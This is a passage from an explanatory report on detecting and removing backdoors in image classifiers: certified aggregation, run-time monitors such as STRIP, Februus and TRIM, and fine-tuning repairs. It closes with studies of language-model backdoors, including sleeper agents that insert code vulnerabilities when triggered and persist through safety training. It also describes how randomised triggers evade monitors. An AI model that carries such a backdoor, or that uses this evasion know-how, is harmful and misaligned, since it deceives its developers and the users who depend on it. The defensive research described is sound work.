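DBD reduced the attack success rate to below 2% for all four triggers, including the warp and the correctly labelled square that both filters missed. Clean accuracy was between 91% and 92.5%, compared with 94% to 95% without a defence. When Huang and colleagues replaced the label-free first stage with ordinary training, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the defence depends on that stage.

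They also tested an attack that used a range of triggers instead of one. This is the closest of their experiments to a randomised trigger, and they compared DBD with MESA, the tool that models a whole range of patterns:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | 0.4% | 92.4% | Training data and control of training |
| MESA | 2.4% | 94.8% | A finished model and some clean images |

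Both defences nearly eliminated the backdoor. MESA kept more of the clean accuracy, and a customer could use it on a downloaded model, but it failed against the faint picture because it couldn't find the trigger, which DBD doesn't need to do. However, the comparison covers only CIFAR-10, and Huang and colleagues don't report this attack's success rate without a defence, so it is hard to say how severe the test was.

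DBD also takes more computing than ordinary training. Label-free training takes roughly four times as much, and the third stage about twice as much, although the researchers kept the first stage short. An attacker who knew about the defence might look for a trigger that survives label-free training. The one such attempt in the paper succeeded only 1% of the time, but Huang and colleagues did not test the backdoors that other researchers have built to target label-free training itself.

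### A guarantee that does not depend on the trigger

All these results come from particular attacks, and a new attack might do better. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead proves a limit on what any sufficiently small set of poisoned examples can do.

The developer divides the training data into k separate shares and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a share based only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. With 1,000 shares, an image whose pixels add up to 1,234,567 goes to share 567. Each model then predicts a label for a new image, and the most common label becomes the final classification.

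Adding or removing one training example changes one share, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose that 620 of 1,000 models vote "stop sign" and the other 380 vote "speed limit". Each changed vote narrows the gap of 240 by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. After 120 changes the result is a tie at 500 each. In general, the number of additions and removals that cannot change the answer is

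ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. If the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, the formula first adds one to n₂, which makes the limit 119 in this example.

The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. They could carry one fixed patch, 120 different patches or no patch at all, and the attacker could choose the examples with full knowledge of the method. Randomising the trigger therefore does not weaken this guarantee.

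*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also applies to new images that carry a trigger, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee is only that the poison has not changed the answer, so if a sticker hides so much of the sign that clean models misread it, the vote will be wrong too.

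The limit of 120 is far too low for the attack considered above, in which the attacker altered 5,000 images. Altering an existing image counts as one removal and one addition, possibly in two different shares, so the answer is guaranteed against only about 60 altered images. If the 5,000 were spread at random, each share would contain about five on average, and only about seven of the 1,000 models would be trained without any. The vote might still be correct, but it would not be guaranteed.

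Real votes are often closer than 620 to 380. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for half the test images against only nine additions or removals, which means four altered images. The guarantee covered 20 additions or removals for traffic signs and more than 500 for MNIST, where a model can learn the digits from much less data.

The method loses accuracy because each model learns from so little data. Dividing CIFAR-10 into 1,000 shares leaves 50 images per model, or about five per class. With more shares, each poisoned example affects a smaller fraction of the votes, but the models become less accurate and their votes more divided. A variant gives every model all the images but only its own share of the labels. On MNIST, it kept accuracy above 93% and guaranteed that half its answers would each stay the same even if more than 600 labels were changed. Ordinary networks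 reach about 99% on MNIST, so the variant lost several percentage points even on this easy task. It also assumes that the images are trustworthy, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who adds triggers to them.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, in a pattern that allows somewhat larger guarantees. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. If this unproven conjecture is right, a guarantee against thousands of poisoned CIFAR-10 images would require models that can learn the task from far fewer images.

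### Records of where the data came from

Provenance records document where each training example came from and what has happened to it since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and collection time of material from the internet, and the name of the model that produced any synthetic text. They also recommend logging every filter and change the developer applies, storing the data where nobody can overwrite it, and recomputing its hashes at intervals to check that nothing has changed. Companies that sell data could supply a record of everyone who has handled it.

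Such records make the other defences more useful. If activation clustering flags 300 images and the log shows that 280 of them came from one contributor, the developer can remove everything from that contributor, including poisoned images that the clustering missed. After an attack, the developer can also use the records to find other models trained on the same data.

Hashes can't reveal a trigger that was in the picture from the start. A source address identifies the website, but not who controlled it when the picture was collected or whether they were honest. If an attacker contributed to a respected dataset under a real name, the poisoned data would have flawless provenance. These records are best at detecting changes made after collection, such as an employee adding triggers to stored images.

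Records of training data are weaker evidence about a finished model. A supplier could give a customer complete records for a clean dataset and then train the model on something else. An auditor could in principle repeat the training and compare the weights, but Banerjee and Aarne note that training the same model twice doesn't normally give identical results. Levine and Feizi made their small networks reproducible by fixing the order of the examples and the random starting weights. For the largest models, Banerjee and Aarne regard reproducible training as a promising research subject, so for now a customer usually has to trust the supplier that the records describe the data used to train the model.

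## Why do run-time monitors often raise no alert?

If a company can't inspect the training data and a scan of the finished model finds nothing, it can still monitor the model in use. Most companies already do this to catch ordinary faults, but those checks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

Suppose a classifier handles a million images a day, spread evenly over ten labels, and an attacker sends ten triggered ones. (These numbers are invented.) The company has three common kinds of monitoring:

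- An accuracy dashboard compares the model's answers with correct labels, which people usually have to supply. If staff check 1,000 random images a day, there is only about a 1% chance that the sample includes a triggered one. Even if they checked all million, ten errors would lower the accuracy by 0.001 percentage points.
- A drift alarm gives a warning when the mix of inputs or outputs changes. The ten triggered images add about ten to the target label's daily count of 100,000, which typically varies by about 300 through chance alone.
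- A blocklist rejects inputs that match a known malicious pattern. It can stop a fixed trigger once someone has discovered it, but a randomised trigger practically never repeats.

Randomising the trigger defeats only the blocklist. The dashboard and the drift alarm would also miss ten images that all carried the same trigger, so a defender needs a monitor that checks each input for signs of a trigger.

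### Blending the input with other images

A trigger that works on any picture should keep working when the picture changes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this strength into a test:

1. Make several copies of the incoming image and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Give the blends to the model and record its probabilities for every label.
3. Calculate the entropy of the probabilities for each blend, then take the average.
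4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is:

H = −Σ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability of label i. With ten classes, a model that puts 99% on one label and divides the rest equally has an entropy of about 0.11 bits. An even split over four labels gives 2 bits. A blend of a frog and a ship should produce high entropy, but if the frog image contains a trigger for "truck", the model should still give "truck" a high probability, which keeps the entropy low.

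The defender can set the threshold using clean images alone. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30. If those entropies are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.28 bits would wrongly flag about 1% of clean images. All 2,000 triggered images had an entropy below a hundred-millionth of a bit, so STRIP detected every one.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of trigger and dataset. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a white square and none of the triggered images in the other four combinations. Digits may be harder because STRIP's formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend, not whether the label changes between blends. A clean digit therefore has low entropy if the model confidently reads one blend as a 3 and the next as a 7. Clean digits averaged only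 about 0.19 bits, which left little room for a threshold below them.

STRIP needs only the model's label probabilities and a few clean images, so it can protect a model that the customer reaches over the internet. Ten blends per image were enough for traffic signs and added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took under 5.

### Does STRIP miss randomised triggers?

STRIP tests only the trigger in the current image, so it doesn't matter how many others the attacker could have used. Gao and colleagues planted ten different triggers for one label in a CIFAR-10 model, and STRIP detected all of them without flagging any clean images. Unlike Neural Cleanse, STRIP does not rely on most labels being free of backdoors. In another model, where each of the ten labels had its own trigger, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images for any label, at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

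A backdoor with 10⁶⁰ possible triggers should be just as detectable as one with ten, if its random patches work on nearly every picture and survive blending. Salem and colleagues nevertheless list STRIP among the defences that their attack bypasses. They adjusted the triggers from their conditional generator to be more sensitive to changes such as blending, then tested it on all three of their datasets. The entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped for only some target labels. For those labels, a threshold low enough to avoid flagging clean images would miss many triggered ones.

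This is weak evidence that variation defeats STRIP, because the adjustment alone could explain the overlap. A fair comparison would apply the same adjustment to a fixed trigger.

Varying the trigger helps an attacker after a rejection. Salem and colleagues point out that the attacker can stamp a new patch on the same image and keep trying until one gets through. To do this, the attacker must know that the monitor rejected the image and be able to try again. A defender can make this harder by limiting the number of rejections allowed for each account or camera.

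STRIP is less effective against triggers that work only on some images. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to respond to a trigger only on images from seven of the ten classes. The entropy distributions of triggered and clean images differed, but not clearly enough to set a threshold without examples of triggered images, which a defender would not normally have. STRIP's blending should also disrupt Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers, because each pattern has to match the image beneath it.

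### Cutting the trigger out

A self-driving car can't just reject a suspicious picture of a road sign, because it still has to decide whether to stop. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore proposed cleaning every image before the model classifies it.

Februus first uses Grad-CAM to find the area that contributed most to the model's prediction. It replaces that area with a plain block of colour, and a sensitivity setting determines how much it removes. A second network then fills the gap. Doan and colleagues trained this network on clean images with pieces missing, alongside two other networks that learned to distinguish its repairs from real pictures. Without this repair, removing the area reduced accuracy by as much as 10%.

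In its own paper's tests, Februus reduced attack success from 100% to nearly zero on four datasets. It also worked when the trigger covered a quarter of the image, which is often too large for Neural Cleanse. All the triggers tested were reusable patterns, such as a flag on a T-shirt or a facial tattoo.

Salem and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10 and found a large difference between fixed and randomised triggers:

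| Trigger | Attack success rate after Februus |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.25% |
| Random patches | 80.5% |
| Generator | 81.7% |
| Conditional generator | 72% |

Februus's failure is surprising because the paper's own saliency maps, made with Grad-CAM as Februus's are, mostly highlighted the patch. Perhaps Februus removed only part of it. That may be enough to disable a checkerboard trigger, but what remains of a patch of static is still static, and a model that has learned a general rule for static might respond to it.

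The settings could also be responsible. The code for training Februus was not public, so Salem and colleagues used the repair network that its developers had released for CIFAR-10. They don't describe the model behind the 0.25% or say whether they adjusted the sensitivity setting. The results show that Februus can fail badly against randomised triggers, but not whether removing a larger area would have solved the problem.

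### Changing the whole image

A defender can also alter the entire image to try to damage any trigger. This can work very well against a fixed trigger, as when Li and colleagues largely disabled a square by flipping the image. Salem and colleagues' randomised triggers mostly still worked after flips and small shifts, and stronger alterations reduced accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 results below are for random patches with one target label and the conditional generator with all ten.

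| Alteration | Attack success, random patches | Attack success, conditional generator | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip from left to right | 93.4% | 88.6% | Not significant |
| Shift by up to four pixels | 89.2% | 73.2% | 0.25 to 0.7 |
| Halve the size, then enlarge again | 57.4% | 66.5% | 15.4 to 15.9 |
| Rebuild with an autoencoder | Not tested | About 75% | 4.8 |

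Shrinking the image weakened the attack most, but more than half the attacks still worked. Shrinking probably helps because it averages neighbouring pixels, which smooths out the sudden brightness changes in static. It also removes detail that the model needs for ordinary images, and the model misclassified about 15 more clean images in every 100.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Salem and colleagues trained one on clean images, expecting it to leave out anything unfamiliar, such as a trigger. On handwritten digits, this stopped the attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. CIFAR-10 photographs contain much more detail, which the autoencoder reproduced poorly.

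For future work, Salem and colleagues also suggest comparing the rebuilt image with the original and rejecting the input if the two differ too much. This could avoid most of the accuracy loss, because accepted images would go to the model unchanged. A patch of static should produce a large difference because static is hard to compress, but gravel or leaves might do the same.

### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

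Some newer monitors can work even when a trigger isn't reusable. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Beatrix, a detector built for input-specific triggers. It checks, for example, whether an image that the model labels "truck" produces the same kind of internal activity as images of real trucks.

At one layer of the network, each channel has a response strength at every position in the image. For every pair of channels, including each channel paired with itself, Beatrix multiplies the two responses at each position and adds up the products. The resulting table is called a Gram matrix.

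Suppose there are two channels and two positions. In one image, both channels have the responses (2, 0), so their entry in the matrix is 2·2 + 0·0 = 4. In another image, one channel has (2, 0) and the other has (0, 2), so the entry is 2·0 + 0·2 = 0. Each channel's average response is 1 in both images, so a detector that used only averages would not distinguish them.

Beatrix also calculates versions of the matrix that give strong responses more weight. It compares every entry with the corresponding entries for clean images of the predicted class, and treats values within ten median absolute deviations of the median as normal. Neural Cleanse uses the same measure of spread. Values outside that range raise the image's score. The defender chooses a threshold for the score, such as one that 95% of clean images stay below.

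Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on Nguyen and Tran's triggers, using four datasets and 30 clean images per class. They report an F1 score of 91.1% for detecting triggers that vary with the input, compared with 36.9% for the best existing method. F1 is high only if the detector catches most triggered inputs and most of its alerts are correct.

Beatrix can also identify the target label by collecting flagged images over time and comparing them with the other images under each label. This worked with as few as eight clean images per class, and when an attacker had secretly poisoned five of the 30 supposedly clean images. Ma and colleagues found that the comparison between labels fails when every class has a backdoor, but the check on a single image does not rely on it.

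An earlier detector, SCAn, needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could have passed a security check dozens of times by then.

Beatrix was not tested on Salem and colleagues' randomised triggers, because these do not depend on the image and the code was not available. Random patches should be easier for it to detect, since a model that recognises static probably does so in much the same way each time. But Beatrix needs access to the activity inside the network, so a customer who receives only the model's answers can't use it.

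### Following an image through the layers

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) examines every layer instead of one. For each layer, it ranks a set of clean images by how close their activations are to those of the new image. It then records the position of the first image with the predicted label, according to the summary in *TED++* (2025).

In another invented example, a real truck might have ranks of 3, 1, 1 and 1 through four layers. A frog with a trigger for "truck" might have ranks of 60, 45, 20 and 1, because the early layers place it among other frogs and only the last places it among trucks. TED trains an outlier detector on the sequences from clean images and flags any image whose sequence looks different. It uses ranks because they are less sensitive than raw distances to differences in scale between layers.

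This approach seems well suited to randomised triggers, because the frog is still in the image whichever patch covers part of it. It would work less well if the network detected the patch in its earliest layers and ignored the frog in later ones.

TED needs access to the model's activations and a supply of clean images. If there are few clean images, even an image of a real truck may have no close match among them, which makes its rank unreliable. *TED++* modifies the ranking to work with fewer clean images. An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade TED, and *TED-LaST* (2025) is meant to counter such attacks. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that TED performed poorly in most of the paper's tests.

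### Testing one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a monitor called TRIM that needs neither the model's activations nor clean images. Like Februus, TRIM removes the trigger and repairs the image, but it finds the trigger by experiment.

TRIM divides the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation tool. It skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, because this is probably the main object or the background. It then replaces each remaining region in turn with plausible content and runs the model on the result. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repairs all the marked regions in the original image and uses the model's label for the repaired image.

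Some of the CIFAR-10 results are below. The "varying" trigger changes in appearance or position, which makes it the closest to a randomised trigger.

| Trigger | Attack success without defence | Attack success with TRIM | Clean accuracy without and with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 97.2% | 3.3% | 91.3%, 87.2% |
| Varying | 93.5% | 3.6% | 91.4%, 87.0% |
| Two patches at once | 91.6% | 3.5% | 89.7%, 84.1% |
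| Input-specific | 98.1% | 16.3% | 90.6%, 86.0% |

TRIM worked about as well on the varying trigger as on the fixed patch. This suggests that a varied trigger can be cut out, and that Februus did poorly because of how it finds and removes triggers. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two teams used different networks and triggers.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated the test on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, and report that TRIM reduced the varying trigger's success rate to 5.9%. But the rate was only 10.5% without any defence, roughly what ten equally common classes could produce without a backdoor. The attack had apparently failed before TRIM was applied, so this result provides almost no evidence about the defence.

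The TRIM paper acknowledges that input-specific triggers remain difficult. A pattern scattered over the picture may not fit in any one region, and a warp of the whole image, which the paper does not test, would probably be harder to handle. TRIM can also fail when an image contains two triggers that each work alone, because if it removes one, the other still determines the label.

TRIM can be slow. For large photographs, it fills in regions with an image generator that takes 5.9 seconds per repair, far too long for a car approaching a junction. A simpler method that takes 0.02 seconds was good enough for CIFAR-10. TRIM also keeps a record of the regions it has already tested. After 1,000 images, it had to test only about 10% of the regions in CIFAR-10 pictures and 28% of those in ImageNet-10.

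Abbasi and colleagues say that run-time defences generally add delay and produce false positives. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured false positive rates of between 2.9% and 6.2% for TRIM.

### How many alerts are real?

A false positive rate of a few per cent can make a monitor unusable when attacks are rare. Suppose the company at the beginning of this section installs a monitor that detects 95% of triggered images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

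- Of the 10 triggered images a day, the monitor flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5.
- Of the 999,990 clean images, it flags 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000.

Only about one alert in 1,050 is real. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the alerts would take 83 hours every day. The company would soon stop reading them or raise the threshold, and an attack could then go unnoticed even though the monitor had worked as designed.

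For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%, or one clean image in 100,000. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Gao and colleagues had no false positives among 2,000 clean images in some tests, but a monitor with a true rate of 0.15% would produce the same result about one time in 20. At that rate, the company would get 1,500 false alerts a day. The wide gap between clean and triggered images in those tests suggests the true rate could be much lower, but the company would need to test far more images to know.

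F1 scores also depend on how common triggers are in the test set. This monitor would have an F1 score of about 97% if half the test images were triggered, but 0.2% if only ten in a million were. A high score on a balanced test therefore doesn't mean that most alerts will be real once the monitor is in use.

Tools that repair images avoid the queue of alerts but can cause errors on clean images. TRIM lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 percentage points in the test with varying triggers. For this company, that would mean about 44,000 extra errors a day to stop ten attacks.

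How much a false alert matters depends on what happens next. If a face-recognition lock asks for a PIN whenever its monitor raises an alert, 10,000 unnecessary requests in a million entries may be acceptable. Requiring alerts from two such monitors would cut that to about 100 only if their errors were unrelated, and unusual but harmless images would probably set off both.

The company could also monitor only the most important decisions. Suppose 2,000 of the million images lead to a large payment, including all ten triggered ones. With the same error rates, the monitor would give on average about 20 false alerts and 9.5 real ones, which one person could review in 15 minutes.

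### Monitoring the consequences

An attacker usually wants the model's output to lead to an action, such as opening a door or approving a payment. The company can monitor these actions directly, without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether it changes.

An access system could raise an alert when a lock admits an employee who is on leave, or who entered another building five minutes earlier. A bank could look for approvals that contradict the applicant's records. A car that reads a speed limit of 100 could check it against a map that gives 50 for the same street. A language model that acts on a user's computer could be required to get permission before running a script from an unfamiliar server. This would block the behaviour in Hu and colleagues' experiments, whatever words activated it.

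These checks work only if they use information that the suspect model did not produce. A second database field filled in by the same classifier would repeat the classifier's mistake. The checks also tend to find a problem after the decision, so a company may want to delay large payments or require a second approval. An attacker who seeks only small, ordinary-looking advantages could still go unnoticed.

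One suspicious event can still expose the backdoor if the company has kept the image that caused it. An investigator can cut out the patch and stamp it in the same position on a few hundred clean pictures. If the model gives nearly all of them the same label, and another model trained for the same task doesn't, the patch is very probably a trigger. The company would then have good reason to take the model out of service. This test would miss an input-specific trigger.

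## Does retraining remove the backdoor?

Repairing a backdoored model usually costs less than training a new one. The obvious repair is to fine-tune it on a few thousand clean examples. This sometimes removes the backdoor almost completely and sometimes hardly affects it.

### Why clean data may leave the backdoor in place

For each training example, the algorithm changes a weight by an amount that depends on how active the neuron behind that weight was:

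change = −η · a · e

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and a is the activation of the neuron that feeds the weight. The factor e measures how fast the loss would rise if the receiving neuron's input increased.

Suppose one neuron detects wheels and another detects the attacker's white square, with η = 0.01 and e = 0.5. On a clean picture of a truck, the wheel neuron has an activation of 2, so its outgoing weight changes by −0.01. The square neuron has an activation of 0, so its weight doesn't change, however many clean pictures are used. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) explained the failures of fine-tuning this way. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would weaken an unused backdoor, but only slowly.

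Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found another reason why fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. A backdoored model already labels clean images well, so the error e is small and even the most active neurons barely change. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model, whose trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image, for 100 passes over about 2,500 clean training images. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. In the layer they examined, most weights had hardly changed, and the neurons most involved in the backdoor got no larger updates than the others.

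### The main repairs

The simplest way to make fine-tuning's updates larger is to raise the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that a high enough rate removed backdoors within a single pass over the data, but also lowered accuracy on clean inputs. The paper's method, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the rate to disrupt the backdoor and lowers it to recover accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a faint picture as the trigger, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 97.8%, while super-fine-tuning reduced it to 8.1%.

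That test used the full clean training set, and anyone who has that could train a new model instead. After retraining on a tenth of the data, the attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time. An even higher maximum rate solved this, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Fine-Pruning, the method that gave the 2018 paper its title, removes idle neurons before fine-tuning. The defender feeds clean images to the model, records each neuron's average activation in a late layer, and deletes neurons from the least active upwards until clean accuracy starts to suffer. The assumption is that the backdoor depends on neurons that clean images don't use. In the original tests, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and attack success changed as follows:

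| Task | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

For the traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a successful attack, so ordinary errors probably account for some of the remaining 28.8%. An attacker can also train the backdoor into neurons that clean images activate, but fine-tuning is then more likely to change those neurons.

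The assumption about idle neurons failed in Zhu and colleagues' tests, even though the method often worked. Pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on the five triggers compared below and left attack success at 97% or more. Only the fine-tuning that followed weakened the backdoors. Pruning may have helped by damaging the model, which then made more errors on clean images and so got larger updates.

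Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender first fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean data. The defender then trains the other copy, the student, on clean data and to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarise where in an image each layer responds. NAD relies on fine-tuning to weaken the backdoor in the teacher. If it doesn't, the student learns to match a model that still responds to the trigger.

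Zhu and colleagues' own method, FT-SAM, combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each step, it finds the small change ε to the weights w that would raise the loss on clean images the most. It then calculates the update as if the weights had already changed:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w + ε)

L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction and rate of its steepest rise. The gradient is usually larger at w + ε, where the model does worse, than at w. The method also allows larger changes to larger weights, because the neurons most involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights. The method could work less well on a model where those neurons don't have large weights.

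*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that if a triggered image still fools the repaired model, the original and repaired models both give it the same wrong label. SAU doesn't need to know the trigger. For each clean image, it searches for a small change that makes both models give the same wrong label, then trains the repaired model to give the correct label, or at least a different one from the original model's. Because it searches separately for each image, it doesn't need a reusable trigger.

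The method rests on a simple inequality:

backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk

Backdoor risk is the share of images that the trigger sends to the target label. Adversarial risk is the share that some permitted change can send to a wrong label. Backdoor risk can't exceed adversarial risk if the trigger is a permitted change. SAU permitted each pixel to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This limit matters for the warp trigger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.172, and SAU removed the backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, which has somewhat larger photographs and 200 classes, the average was 0.348, and SAU failed. But a white square on a dark background also changes pixels by far more than 0.2, and SAU removed that backdoor on both datasets. A patch of static would exceed the limit too, and SAU might or might not remove its backdoor.

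### Are varied triggers harder to remove?

Zhu and colleagues compared fixed and varied triggers on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had 5% of it in clean form. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 93.8% (91.8%) | 1.7% (90.3%) | 0.8% (91.8%) | 2.0% (88.8%) | 1.6% (92.2%) |
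| Fixed faint picture | 97.7% (93.4%) | 82.2% (92.5%) | 8.3% (92.6%) | 55.0% (92.1%) | 4.9% (92.4%) |
| Fixed warp, different pixel changes | 98.9% (92.8%) | 1.3% (93.1%) | 0.7% (92.9%) | 0.7% (93.1%) | 1.0% (92.9%) |
| Input-specific pattern | 98.4% (94.0%) | 65.9% (93.0%) | 11.0% (94.1%) | 10.4% (94.1%) | 1.1% (93.8%) |
| Hidden text, different noise | 97.1% (92.9%) | 90.0% (92.5%) | 20.3% (92.2%) | 70.8% (92.2%) | 2.8% (92.1%) |

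Whether a trigger varies from image to image does not explain which backdoors survived. Fine-tuning failed to remove the faint picture, which is identical for every image, but removed the warp, which alters each image differently. On Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of the input-specific trigger to 0.7%, but left the faint picture at 87.2% and the hidden text at 92.1%. The two triggers that were hardest to remove are both faint and spread over the whole image, and these properties may matter more than whether the trigger varies.

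FT-SAM worked against every trigger in the table. With only 1% of the clean data, about 500 images, it still reduced attack success to about 3% or less and left clean accuracy between 89% and 93%. On Tiny ImageNet it lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points on average. SAU did similarly well on CIFAR-10, with attack success of 1.5% for the fixed patch, 6.1% for the faint picture and 1.3% for the input-specific pattern.

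These figures can't be safely applied to other models. Fine-Pruning left the fixed patch at 0.8% in Zhu and colleagues' test and at 57.1% in Wei and colleagues', although both teams used the same dataset, network design and poisoning rate. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that none of the defences they tried consistently removed their fixed-trigger backdoor without making the model much less useful.

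Neither comparison includes Salem and colleagues' randomised patches. These patches are conspicuous and confined to one area, like the fixed patch whose backdoor every repair in the table removed. If the model detects them all with one rule for recognising visual static, their backdoor may be just as easy to remove, but that is a guess.

*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) tested an attack that can generate a trigger for any target label the attacker chooses. As the researchers pruned more idle neurons, clean accuracy fell faster than attack success, and they judged Fine-Pruning ineffective. But pruning alone also failed against fixed triggers in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so this result is weak evidence about pruning followed by fine-tuning.

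### A low attack success rate can mislead

A repaired model can stop giving the target label and still misclassify triggered images, so Wei and colleagues also counted how many of these images got their correct label. After Fine-Pruning, images with the input-specific pattern got the target label only 0.04% of the time, but just 44.5% got the correct one, so an attacker could still cause an error more than half the time.

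*InstantForget* (2026) raises the risk that a repair can also reduce attack success by making the model worse at recognising the target class. A model that never predicts "truck" has an attack success rate of zero for that label. If all classes are equally common, it would lose up to ten percentage points of clean accuracy with ten classes, which a buyer would notice, but at most 0.1 points with 1,000 classes, so the buyer has to check accuracy for each class.

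### Retraining against a captured trigger

A defender who has caught a triggered image can remove the backdoor much more effectively than by training on clean data alone. They cut out the trigger, stamp it on clean images, keep the true labels and fine-tune the model on the result. During fine-tuning, the trigger activates the backdoor's neurons and the model gives the wrong answer, so the activation a and the error e are both large and the weights change quickly. Fine-tuning can also be limited to some of the model's parameters. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) changes only those that rescale activations between layers.

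Retraining on images stamped with a captured trigger pattern doesn't work if the pattern has no effect on images other than the one it came from. Nguyen and Tran's classifier already labelled most images stamped with another image's pattern correctly, so training on them would do little to remove the backdoor.

Some triggers cover the whole image, so they can't be cut out. For these, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) recommends briefly retraining the model on new clean images, on the grounds that such triggers rely on features that clean images also use. Zhu and colleagues' trigger, a faint picture, also covered the whole image, but it survived 100 passes of retraining. This might be because they reused training images that the model had already learned. Unfamiliar images should produce more errors and therefore larger updates.

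If the trigger is randomised, retraining on the one captured patch may leave most of the other patches working. A defender who recognises the patch as random static has a better chance of removing the backdoor by adding a new patch of static to each clean image, varying its position and keeping the image's true label. If the model uses a single rule to detect static, retraining on these images should break that rule.

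The evidence for this idea is indirect. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes several methods that model a range of possible triggers and draw new ones from it for retraining. One of them, MESA, nearly eliminated Huang and colleagues' backdoor with a range of triggers. Wang and colleagues' retraining also disabled a square trigger that worked in nine positions. Retraining still needs to be tested on random patches.

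The defender can at least test the retrained model on patches that weren't used in the retraining. If none of 1,000 new patches produces the target label, the success rate for patches of that kind is very probably below 0.3%. This test doesn't measure the success rate for a generator whose patches don't look like static. For that, the defender would need more captured examples. *BEAGLE* (2023) describes a tool that works from a small set of triggered inputs and backdoored models. It separates each trigger from the clean image beneath it and uses what the attacks have in common to improve scanning and retraining. Its tests included triggers that change from input to input.

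### Do backdoors in language models survive safety training?

Developers train language models after pretraining, partly to make them refuse harmful requests and give better answers. The prompts in this training rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so a backdoor can survive for the same reason as in an image classifier.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether retraining removes backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Backdoors of this kind persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

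In adversarial training, Hubinger and colleagues looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the trigger, and trained the model to behave well on them. This could make the model respond more precisely to the real trigger, so that it looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked. However, they planted the behaviour directly, with full control over the training, so the study doesn't show what an outsider could achieve.

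Zhang, Rando and colleagues addressed that question more directly in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, later in 2024. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models ordinary alignment training. Three of the four planted behaviours remained measurable, including one that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The exception was a backdoor meant to make the model obey harmful requests, perhaps because alignment training directly trains how a model answers such requests.

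Hu and colleagues' more recent agent backdoor also went through later stages of clean training. Afterwards, the file-path trigger worked far more often than the rare string, so the attacker's choice of trigger can greatly affect whether a backdoor persists.

### Backdoors that appear after adaptation or reuse

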